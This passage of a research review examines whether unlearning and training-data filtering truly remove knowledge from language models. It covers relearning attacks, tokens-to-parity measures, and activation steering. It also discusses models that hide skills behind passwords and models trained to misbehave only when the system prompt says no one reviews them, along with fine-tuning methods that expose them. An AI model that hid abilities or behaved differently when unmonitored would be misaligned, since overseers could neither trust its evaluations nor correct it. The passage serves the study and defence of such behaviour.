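*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes tests of image classifiers retrained from scratch without one class of images. They recognised none of the images in the missing class at first, but between 58% and 100% after relearning, depending on the class and the relearning method. Training only a new final layer, with the rest of the network frozen, gave 80% to 100%. The features the network had learned from other images were already enough to tell the missing class apart. Without the retrained classifiers for comparison, a rise from 0% to 90% in an unlearned classifier could look like proof of hidden knowledge.

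*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test that avoids most of this problem. It requires facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events. The developer applies an unlearning method to all of them. The evaluator then splits them at random into five groups, fine-tunes the model on four and tests it only on the fifth.

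Learning the dates of 628 other events doesn't tell a model whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If fine-tuning on those dates improves the model's answers to held-out questions like this one, the information must already have been in its weights. The fine-tuning can undo the change that stopped the model from answering, because unlearning affected all five groups in the same way. Hinton and Plaut's network recovered its unpractised pairs for a similar reason.

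Deeb and Roger define removal as complete when the weights after unlearning have zero mutual information with the answer. This means that if the organisation had been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different from what they are now. A high score on the held-out questions rules out complete removal, while a score near chance makes it plausible but doesn't prove it.

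The design requires the facts to be independent, so Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of the birth years, fine-tuned it on four groups of them, and tested it on the fifth. The highest accuracy they got was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. With about 300 test answers, sampling error could account for several points of that difference, and picking the best result from several training settings would widen the gap further.

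The results were very different for facts the model had learned in its original training. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Meta's Llama 3 model with eight billion weights: RMU, a variant of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers. They divided each unlearned model's held-out accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. When unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities, this ratio was at least 88% for every method, so most of the information was still there.

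That ratio is well above zero even for a model that knows nothing. Such a model still gets a quarter of four-choice questions right by guessing, so it has a "recovery" of 31% if the original model scores 80%. Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays, which they had to teach the model before removing them. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the ratio for the birthdays was below 35%, so little or nothing may have survived. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. Tests on freshly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look better than it is.

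They also tested the method on a model they knew still contained the information. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then tried to make it forget them by changing only the second half. The knowledge remained in the first half, but accuracy fell to 35%. Retraining quickly brought accuracy back to 83%.

Later experiments have found the same pattern. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made a smaller Llama model forget a set of facts until it got none of them right. In the strongest case, fine-tuning it on a tenth of those facts raised its accuracy on the rest to above 60%.

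The accuracy gained from retraining can mislead when comparing unlearning methods. Suppose one method cuts accuracy from 80% to 30%, and retraining brings it back to 60%. Another cuts it only to 50%, and retraining brings it back to 70%. The first model gained 30 points and the second only 20, but the second ends up with more of the knowledge. To avoid this problem, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares versions of two models that score almost the same after unlearning. It measures recovered knowledge by held-out accuracy after retraining, not by the gain.

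### Recovery from unrelated text

If retraining mainly removes an obstacle, the examples might not need to be about the forgotten subject. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this with six versions of Llama 3, each treated with a different method for unlearning hazardous biology. The original model answered 73.2% of a set of biology questions correctly, and the version treated with RMU answered 28.1%. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the RMU version scored 69.5%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 62.5% to 59.2%.

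Mathematics problems don't teach biology, and the model can't have improved at everything, because its general knowledge score fell. General improvement does fit the results for another of the six versions, whose biology score rose from 26.4% to 54.1% and general knowledge score from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had damaged that model's abilities broadly, and fine-tuning repaired some of the damage. A third version gained only about five points in biology.

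Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate how much knowledge has come back. In a separate test, removing one pattern from the model's internal activity restored some biology answers without any fine-tuning. In a sample of these restored answers, only 40% to 47% had written explanations that supported them. But the figure was only 60% to 63% for answers that had been right all along, so the unlearning itself caused much of the incoherence.

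When training on harmless text brought back forgotten knowledge, researchers first attributed this to the text's subject. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that text closely related to the forgotten subject brought back more knowledge than loosely related text, and that meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum") brought back a little.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that comparison. The related and unrelated texts differed in length, so one pass through each gave the models different amounts of training. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the final score could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of training steps and recorded the best score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, filler text led to about as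 much recovery as text about Harry Potter.

They then tested whether sentence structure matters more than subject. They made a model forget ten authors from a set of invented ones commonly used to test unlearning. The test questions asked for an author's full name, such as that of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One relearning set had other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born. The other had questions that asked for the full names of different authors.

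After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the questions about the same authors brought back none of the names in the test, even though those questions contained the names the model was supposed to have forgotten. Training on the questions about different authors, which contained none of the forgotten names, restored them after a few updates. The pattern held across three unlearning methods.

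Yoon and colleagues traced the difference to what unlearning had suppressed. Answers to the name questions all began with similar words, such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning raised the loss more on these words than on the names. Fine-tuning on questions with the same structure restored the opening, and the model then gave the name again. When the researchers rewrote the questions in many different forms before unlearning, the loss rose about equally on the names and the standard wording. After 50 unlearning steps, retraining no longer brought the names back.

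An evaluator who chooses relearning examples only by subject could therefore get a score near chance from a model that still has the knowledge. The examples should also match the form of the test questions. Yoon and colleagues tested knowledge of invented authors, which the model had learned in fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over fully to knowledge from its original training. However, the biology knowledge recovered by training on mathematics problems did come from original training.

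*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes a view on which unlearning blocks a shared route to many facts but leaves the facts themselves in place. On this view, retraining on a few facts reopens the route, and which of the others come back depends largely on how the retraining happens to go. A fact that stays lost may therefore be just as present in the weights as one that returns.

### Recovery without training

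Skipping the fine-tuning is another way to answer the objection about teaching. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught two models facts about invented authors, then made the models forget a small number of them. They compared each model's internal activity before and after unlearning and found a direction in which unlearning had shifted it. Pushing the activity back along that direction while the model answered questions restored 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 90% in Google's Gemma 2. This didn't change the weights, so the models could not have relearned anything. Most of the shift was in the later layers, and the earlier ones were largely intact.

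The evaluator needs a copy of the model from before unlearning to find the direction, which limits when the method can be used. That copy also contains the facts, so a little information about them could in principle leak into the correction. But using a single correction for all the questions leaves much less room for leakage than fine-tuning does, and the correction worked across several languages.

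Goel and colleagues looked for leftover information without trying to restore any answers. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of models after unlearning, and the classifiers could still identify which texts belonged to the forgotten set for all the major unlearning methods they tried. But recognising a text is easier than recalling its contents, so this is weaker evidence that the facts survived.

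### When the knowledge doesn't come back

A model that fails to relearn has not necessarily lost the knowledge, because unlearning can damage a model so badly that it learns everything slowly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning test on 11 unlearned versions of a Llama model. Two versions that had kept their general abilities regained 27 and 30 percentage points on the forgotten subjects. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, and they would have looked the most successful if only the forgotten subjects had been tested.

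*UNO* (2025) shows that an unlearned model can resist relearning more than a model that never had the knowledge. The experiments made image generators forget one kind of image and then retrained them on 20 examples of it. With handwritten digits, the unlearned generators produced the forgotten digit less often than a generator trained from scratch without it. An unlearned model can't know less about the digit than a model that never saw it, so the unlearning must have made the digit harder to learn. With photographs of faces, the forgotten feature came back more easily than in a generator trained from scratch without it. Each result comes from a single run with 128 generated images, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

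Some developers train models to resist fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful material. After trying many training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model, so a failure with a single setting would not have shown that the method works.

Their design could miss information that the model still has. If unlearning hid each fact separately, for example in a different layer, retraining on some facts might not help recover the others.

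The design also works only for facts that are independent of one another, and Deeb and Roger say that it can't test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. This seriously limits tests of knowledge about people. An evaluator could hold out particular facts, such as the results of individual psychology experiments, if learning some of them didn't help a model guess the others. But false-belief stories all depend on the same idea, that people act on what they believe. A model that learns this from 20 stories can apply it to the next 1,000, so a high score on held-out stories doesn't show that it had learned the idea before the test. Speech recognition is also a skill, and Plantinga and colleagues tested it by comparing relearning speed with the learning speed of models that had the same kind of training history but had not been trained on the language being tested.

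## How quickly do models learn a subject that was kept out of their training?

An evaluator can often compare an unlearned model with a copy from before unlearning. A model trained on filtered data has no such earlier version, because it never learned the subject, or learned only a little of it.

Evaluators compare the restricted model with an unrestricted twin. The twin is the same size and is trained with the same procedure on the same amount of text, but its text includes the subject. Its performance shows what a model of this kind normally learns, and evaluators measure how much teaching the restricted model needs to catch up. Four recent experiments did this with medicine or biology, but none tested knowledge about people.

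### Tokens to parity and compute slowdown

Tokens to parity is the amount of fine-tuning text a restricted model needs before its loss on unseen text about the subject is as low as its twin's:

*P* = the smallest *n* for which *L*(restricted, *n*) ≤ *L*(twin, 0)

This measure is examples to threshold, with the twin's loss as the threshold. The evaluator counts tokens rather than examples because running text doesn't divide naturally into examples. The evaluator fine-tunes only the restricted model.

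Compute slowdown is a different measure and involves no fine-tuning. It compares the restricted model with unfiltered models that used less computation in training:

slowdown = computation spent on the restricted model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on the subject

If a restricted model trained with 1,000 units of computation predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10, its slowdown on medicine is 100. Slowdown measures how far behind the restricted model is when its training ends, while tokens to parity measures how much more text it must train on to catch up.

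In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages. They kept medicine out in three ways. Document filtering dropped every page that a classifier judged to be medical. Loss masking kept the pages but did not train the model to predict the medical tokens in them. Token removal replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

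For the largest models, document filtering caused about a 30-fold slowdown and token removal more than a 7,000-fold slowdown. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so computation grew with the square of the size, and a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. On medical text, the token-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights was about as good as an ordinary model with 22 million.

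Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models, along with comparison models unlearned with RMU, on research papers from PubMed, a database of medical and life-science literature. At the largest size, the RMU model needed the fewest tokens to reach parity. The model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many, the one with loss masking 3 times as many and the one with token removal 13 times as many.

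The 13-fold difference is mostly due to how thorough the filtering was. When only the obviously medical pages were removed, the model learned medicine almost as fast as one that had just been through unlearning. Only about 23% of the training documents contained no medical tokens, so dropping whole documents leaves many stray medical sentences in the rest, and models can learn from these. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

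The two measures also give conflicting results as models grow. Slowdown rises with size, which makes filtering look more effective, but larger models need less fine-tuning to reach parity, as a share of their original training. Both results would follow if larger models learn more from each token, since the unfiltered twin would then learn more medicine in training and the restricted model would learn faster in fine-tuning.

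### Ruling out a weaker learner

A restricted model might need many tokens to relearn a subject because it is worse at learning anything. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Beyond Data Filtering*, when they trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to keep out biology, which was 3.7% of the text.

The researchers used two filters. The weak one removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They also tried a method called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Biology articles update only that part, and the developer sets its weights to zero after training. The rest of the network learns little biology, even from articles the classifier mislabelled, because these tend to update the reserved part as well.

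In the relearning test, each model was fine-tuned on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. For comparison, RMU was also applied to the unfiltered model.

| | Compute slowdown on biology | Biology tokens to parity |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | not reported | 13 million |
| Weak filter | about 20 | 85 million |
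| Strict filter | about 25 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | about 100 | 92 million |

A model trained with gradient masking was about five times further behind than one trained with the weak filter, as measured by slowdown. It was only 8% slower to reach parity, though, so an evaluator can't infer one number from the other.

Even that 8% was open to doubt, since the masked model might have learned biology slowly because it was a poorer model overall. Gradient masking had reduced its general ability somewhat, and its loss on subjects such as history and geography matched that of an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation. The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on these subjects, because they had trained on more non-biology text in place of the biology.

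As a check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the models matched on general competence. For each filtered model, they used a copy saved during training whose general-knowledge loss equalled that of the finished masked model. These copies came from step 8,500 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one, out of about 9,700. The masked model now reached parity at about the same point as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which they took as a sign that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

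The adjustment was small because the models were nearly equal to begin with. It would have mattered much more if the restriction had removed a large part of the training text.

### Parity after a hundred thousand tokens

The amount of fine-tuning in these experiments varies widely. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment with document filters that removed 20% of the training text. Their filtered model with about a billion weights reached parity after 0.10 million PubMed tokens. That is less text than a long novel, and it amounts to two or three updates of about 41,000 tokens each.

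In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a list of 6,178 that are typical of research on dangerous pathogens, which removed about 8% of the documents. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens, in two passes through 24,453 scientific papers on dangerous pathogens, and report that the models resisted learning the subject throughout. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training.

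The difference probably arises mainly because Glarou and Jaggi based their count on the loss on running text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions.

Before any fine-tuning, Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model was slightly worse than its twin at predicting PubMed papers, by about 0.3 bits per token (converted from the paper's natural-log units). Most words in a medical paper can be predicted without medical knowledge. In a made-up example, 75 of every 1,000 tokens depend on medical facts, and the filtered model loses 4 extra bits on each of them, which adds up to 300 bits, or 0.3 per token. Fine-tuning that teaches the model the section headings, citations and stock phrases of research papers could save a third of a bit on each of the other 925 tokens, or about 300 bits in total. The filtered model would then reach parity with its twin without having learned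 any of the medical facts.

The twin had no chance to make the same gain. It had trained on educational web pages and got no fine-tuning on research papers.

Glarou and Jaggi's own results support this reading. They also measured the models' loss on the correct answers to medical questions. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model with 521 million weights had a loss about 2.0 bits per token higher than its twin's. When it reached parity on PubMed text, the gap on the questions was still 2.2 bits. The two smaller models they checked at that point had hardly changed either.

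The Wikipedia experiment fits too. Its models used encyclopedia articles for both training and relearning, so they had little new style to learn and could catch up mainly by learning biology. They needed 85 to 92 million tokens, well over half of the about 137 million tokens of biology in English Wikipedia.

O'Brien and colleagues had to make sure that their questions measured knowledge. On the standard test, which has four options per question, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models all answered about a third of the questions correctly from the options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. In a harder version, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered one 24.4%, about the same as guessing.

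The researchers also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to multiple-choice questions. They trained an unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 100,000 documents of general multiple-choice questions, after removing any that touched on the biology that had been filtered out. Each model gained about two points on the biology test and the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points, so practice with the format had not revealed any hidden knowledge of biology in the filtered model.

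The training procedure may also explain some of the difference between the experiments. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that brought each model to parity fastest. O'Brien and colleagues report a single, much lower rate, and they say that other attacks might well recover more.

### Slow learning without absence

Glarou and Jaggi's main experiment is a reason not to conclude from slow learning that a model lacked the knowledge, even if fast learning suggests that it already had most of it.

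They started from the same filtered text but added a second treatment they call suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the documents the filter had removed. This step raised its loss on medical text, while the ordinary steps kept improving everything else. They also applied RMU to finished filtered models. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model needed to reach parity with an unfiltered model of the same size, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

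| Weights | Filtered | Filtered, then RMU | Filtered and suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the suppressed model needed about 20 times as much text to learn medicine as the model trained only on filtered data. Yet both had ordinary training on the same filtered documents, and the suppressed model had also processed a lot of medical text in training that pushed it away from the subject.

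Suppression may have erased some medical knowledge that had got past the filter, in which case the suppressed model did know less. But its loss before fine-tuning suggests that it had also learned to predict badly whenever text looked medical. On PubMed papers, its loss was about 11.6 bits per token above the twin's, compared with 0.3 for the filtered model. This means that, on average, the suppressed model gave the correct next token about 3,000 times less probability than the twin did. A model that simply lacked medical knowledge would still predict the ordinary English in a medical paper, as the filtered model did. Fine-tuning therefore had to undo the suppressed model's learned bad predictions as well as teach it medicine.

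In a smaller experiment, Glarou and Jaggi applied suppression to 113-million-weight models trained on the complete text, including all the medical pages. These models also needed fine-tuning to match the twin's loss, although they had trained on the same text, so the deficit must have come from the suppression. The comparison rests on one fine-tuning run per model. Combining suppression with filtering worked better than suppression alone.

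The image generators that relearned a digit more slowly than a generator that had never seen it are an earlier example of obstruction. Glarou and Jaggi don't claim to know how much of their own effect is obstruction, and they leave open whether suppressed models hold less medical knowledge or hold it in a form that is harder to build on. On their medical questions, the suppressed model with 521 million weights was still further behind its twin at parity than the filtered model was, so nothing suggests that it had hidden medical ability. But an evaluator can't determine which explanation is right from the model's slow learning alone.

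An unusually high initial loss is a warning sign, but a poor predictor of how slowly the model will learn. In one variant, Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share the running statistics that the training algorithm uses to scale its updates. At 224 million weights, this made the gap between the model's initial PubMed loss and its twin's about three times as large as it was with separate statistics. Nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model reached parity sooner than the one with separate statistics.

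Training on unrelated text is a more useful check because it can remove an obstacle without teaching the subject, as the mathematics problems did for unlearned biology. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous pathogens. Models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on a subject, quickly lost their protection, while the filtered models' scores did not change. If a filtered model stays ignorant after both related and unrelated training, that is much better evidence that the knowledge is absent than slow learning from related text alone. Glarou and Jaggi did not report this check for their suppressed models.

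How an evaluator should interpret slow learning depends on why the test is being run. For a developer who publishes a model's weights and fears that someone will train it for harmful work, slowness is valuable whatever causes it. Even then the protection is weak, since 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the text that the model originally trained on. For a developer who wants a system without any model of its overseers, slow learning caused by obstruction could be misleading. Suppression adds about 2% to the cost of training and improved the result of this test 20-fold. A developer who had to show a high number of tokens to parity could use suppression to get one and still have a model that knew something about people.

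### From medicine to people

Two of the four experiments deliberately kept knowledge about people in the training data. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine excludes psychology, psychiatry and mental illness, and so does Glarou and Jaggi's. The effect showed when Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, a kind of food poisoning. A model trained with loss masking on medical tokens blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. It hadn't learned the medicine, so it answered with material it had learned about people.

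Some of the findings probably carry over. A social science curriculum contains many precise facts, such as the results of particular experiments, the names of persuasion techniques and the criteria for diagnosing a personality disorder. Like facts about pathogens, these appear in a limited set of documents, which a filter can look for. Relearning studies of any subject also need a twin, matching on general competence, and test questions alongside text loss.

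O'Brien and colleagues wanted to explain why filtering had worked for biology when other teams had found that removing toxic text from training data didn't reliably make models safer. They hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies, such as being toxic or complying with harmful requests, which don't need precise knowledge.

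Working out what other people believe is a skill, so it belongs in neither category, but it resembles the tendencies in that a huge range of documents can teach it. A sentence such as "She went back to the café because she thought she had left her umbrella there" shows someone acting on a belief, and it could appear in a novel, a police report or a restaurant review. Medicine was already hard to isolate, since about three quarters of the documents contained some trace of it. Examples of people acting on their beliefs are probably even more common, and a classifier would have far fewer distinctive words to identify them by.

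Models can learn a lot from material that filtering misses. Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep out the Spanish. Filtering became much less effective once even a small share of the Spanish stories got through. Gradient masking worked better. In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from one million. A method like this might suit knowledge about people, because it doesn't depend on finding every document. But Spanish and English use largely different words, so the network can easily separate them. Knowledge about people may be harder to separate, because information about what a character believes is often in the same sentence as information about cafés and umbrellas.

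Matching the models on general competence would also be harder. A developer who removed everything about people would have to discard most fiction, news, history and conversation, which might be well over half of the text. Rathi and Radford found that stricter filters made their models worse at other subjects, and they removed at most 50% of the tokens. The restricted model would be much weaker at ordinary English than its twin. If the evaluator compensated by using an early copy of the twin, as Shilov and colleagues did with their filtered models, that copy would also have been trained on less text about people, which would defeat the purpose of the comparison. It would be better to match the two models on subjects that both were fully trained on, such as physics or mathematics, and accept that they will differ in everyday language.

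The difference in language would affect tokens to parity most. A model that had never read a story would have to learn how dialogue, characters and scenes usually look on the page. Its loss on fiction could fall steeply during the first few updates for that reason alone, as the filtered models' loss on PubMed papers probably did. False-belief questions would be a more direct test if the evaluator first taught both models the question format using stories in which no character is mistaken.

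## Does fast learning show hidden knowledge or just a good learner?

Suppose a restricted model reaches 90% on new false-belief stories after only 20 examples, when its developer had hoped it would need thousands. Hidden knowledge about people would explain this, but so would four other things. The model may learn everything quickly. The 20 stories may have been enough to teach the skill from scratch. The test may have a shortcut that lets the model answer correctly without tracking beliefs. Or the model may have learned to track beliefs from something other than people, such as games. All five can produce the same learning curve, so the evaluator needs other evidence to choose between them.

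### Five explanations for one curve

If the model already has the knowledge, treatments that teach nothing about the subject should also bring it out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations often brought the skill back without the password, and could also bring back other locked skills that the demonstrations did not cover.

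*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction without changing its weights. On eleven password-locked models, it worked about as well as fine-tuning. It closed 94% and 99% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores in two versions of the Mistral model, but only 44% in Google's Gemma 2. Shifting the activity in a random direction recovered almost nothing, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a similar intervention, also without training, helped most when the skill was already dormant in the model.

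The method used to bring out hidden skills has to suit the task. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), prompting worked on multiple-choice tests, but only fine-tuning brought out a hidden ability to write code. The grafting method later did so in three code-writing models.

A model that learns everything quickly should also be quick on a control task of the same form and difficulty about something it cannot have encountered before. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) relied on comparisons of this kind in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, though they were looking for hidden tendencies rather than hidden abilities. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave in one way each, for example by ignoring a danger the user had mentioned, but only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Five control copies never misbehaved.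 Ten prompting attacks did not distinguish the two groups.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, letting only a random 5% of the trainable weights change. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour learned it faster than its control. Next they trained each of the five misbehaving models on all five behaviours. Four of them came close to their fully trained level only on their own behaviour, so they were not just fast learners. The fifth behaviour, stopping partway through a list of tasks, was hard for every model, including the one that already had it.

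The limit on trainable weights was essential. When Kane and colleagues let too many weights change, the controls caught up, because a good learner with enough trainable weights can learn almost any behaviour from 450 examples. When they let too few change, no model learned anything.

They found the same pattern in a model that nobody had tampered with. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights free to change, training on false claims about code reached 64% of the level from full training, while training on the other two behaviours reached 0%.

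The model may also learn quickly because the examples explain the idea being tested. A story about David's wine might come with only the answer "garage", or with an explanation that David didn't see Marta move the bottle and so still thinks it is where he left it. If such explanations account for the fast learning, replacing them with answers alone should slow the model down a great deal. A model that already has the idea should need only the answers, which for 20 two-way questions contain at most 20 bits.

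Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that fine-tuning in general only trains a model to imitate examples, which may come from a stronger model, a search program or an expert. It can therefore give the model something it would never have produced by itself.

A shortcut in the test is harder to notice, because measures of learning speed cannot detect it. Donoway and colleagues stress that excess description length records how much a model's predictions improve, whether through understanding, pattern matching or memorisation. Suppose the right answer is the original place in every training story where a character leaves the room. A model could learn to pick the original place whenever somebody leaves. The evaluator can test for this with a story in which Marta phones David to tell him that the wine is now in the fridge.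 A model that has learned about beliefs should change its answer to the fridge, while one using the shortcut will still choose the garage.

The remaining explanation is that the model transfers what it knows about other agents to people. Game players, animals and computer programs also act on information that may be out of date. A backup program with an old index looks for a file in the folder where the file used to be, much as David looks for his wine in the garage. A model trained on software manuals, chess commentary and studies of animal behaviour might learn from them that an agent acts on its own information. It would then only have to learn from the twenty stories that people do the same.

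Such a model should do well on false-belief stories about foxes or programs, perhaps before any fine-tuning. It should be much slower to learn skills that have no close counterpart outside human life, such as working out why a dinner guest praises a soup he has barely touched. A model with hidden knowledge of people should learn both quickly.

Kane and colleagues found some evidence that a model can learn a behaviour faster if it already has a related one. They tested seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models that were each given a hidden behaviour, and trained them on examples that were related to that behaviour but not identical to it. For instance, they trained a model with a hidden hostility to AI regulation on answers that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. All seven learned faster than the ordinary model they came from. An evaluator who saw only that result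 could easily name the wrong behaviour.

### Eliciting and teaching

Training can raise a model's score from 50% to 90% either by bringing out an ability the model already has (elicitation) or by giving it one it lacked (teaching). The two should differ in how much the training had to add.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested whether hidden knowledge speeds up learning. They taught a Llama model with eight billion weights the codes that a medical database gives to signs of disease, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Before training, the model's most likely answer was right for 22 of 800 codes. The researchers also sampled 50 answers for each code from the model's probabilities, and counted a fact as latent if at least one was right. The database has about 19,000 codes, so 50 blind guesses would include the right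 code for only about one fact in 400.

The model learned the latent facts after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, and the others after 11.4. Because the same model learned both groups, general learning ability can't explain the difference. Latent facts might have been more common in medical writing, so the researchers adjusted for how often the terms and codes appear there. After this adjustment, the model still learned latent facts at more than two and a half times the rate of the others, averaged over all of training.

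But by the end of 20 passes, the model had also learned about 70% of the facts it had shown no trace of, so a high score after training is weak evidence of what the model knew beforehand. Some of those facts may also have had a trace too faint to find. If a model gives the right code 1% of the time, 50 attempts will all miss it about 60% of the time.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi then trained the model on 400 codes from a second database and tested it on 400 others. Before training, the model got 379 of the held-out codes wrong, and during training it got 22 of these right. Nearly all the improvement was among the 40 or so codes that had shown a trace.

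Another approach limits how much training can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper from Donoway's group, fine-tuned models but let only a small random subset of weights change. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the improvement from fine-tuning the whole model, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it.

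Even at 32 bits each, 100 weights can store at most 3,200 bits, which is 400 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold a difficult skill, so most of what the model needed must have been in the weights that didn't change. But those weights may have held only the components of the skill. One half is also the best case, and the abilities that matter most for safety may be in the other half.

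According to Donoway and colleagues, as the training set grows, the excess description length per example should fall steadily in elicitation but can rise at first in teaching. They explain this with two simplified cases.

The first is like the earlier case of the eight possible readings, except that one example is enough to identify the right reading. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If the three look equally likely, the first example adds 1.6 bits of excess and improves every later answer. Later examples add no excess, so the total stays at 1.6 bits and the average per example shrinks.

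A single yes-or-no answer can take much more than 1 bit to encode. For example, if a model considers 1,000 rules equally plausible and only one gives "yes" to a certain question, the answer "yes" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and takes about 10 bits to encode. After that answer, only one rule is left.

In the other case, the skill has many separate parts. For example, a model might have to learn 100 customs of an unfamiliar society. Each training question is about one custom chosen at random, and one example is enough to learn it. The model's loss is 1 bit on a question about a custom it doesn't know and zero on a question about one it does.

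After 10 questions, the model has seen about 9.6 customs, for a total loss of 9.6 bits. It still hasn't learned the other 90.4, so its loss on ten new questions would be about 9.0 bits. The excess is only about 0.5 bits because what it has learned rarely helps with the next question. After 100 questions, it has seen about 63.4 customs and its loss on another 100 questions would be 36.6 bits, so the excess is 26.8 bits. The excess per question is about five times as large as it was after 10 questions.

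| Training questions | Excess per question, one decisive example | Excess per question, 100 customs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 100 | 0.016 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 180 | 0.009 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.002 bits | 0.10 bits |

The right-hand column peaks when there are about 1.8 times as many questions as parts, and falls once the model has seen nearly all the customs.

A skill that depends on a single difficult idea can also produce a rise. In the lamp puzzle, the excess per observation is about zero after ten observations and 0.67 bits after 30, when the learner has all 20 bits it needs to identify the switches that matter. The excess per observation only falls after that. If false-belief reasoning is new to a model, its curve might look more like this one than like the curve for the customs.

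Some tasks might produce these patterns just because they are easier. Donoway and colleagues therefore changed what the model knew and kept the task the same. Before measuring a model on a target task, they taught it a component skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol. This cut the information the model needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the excess per example then behaved as it does in elicitation.

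*Bits That Count* (2026) reports similar results for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and often a few bits from one example were enough to achieve a large part of a model's best performance. None of these tasks tested social skills.

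The experiment with component skills is also relevant to the transfer explanation. The researchers had taught the model one of these skills, and that alone made later training on the target task look like elicitation. Similarly, a restricted model that had learned from chess games to track what each player is planning might need very few stories about people. Its learning curve would show that it already had most of the component skills, but not that they came from knowledge of people.

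### How hard the evaluator looks

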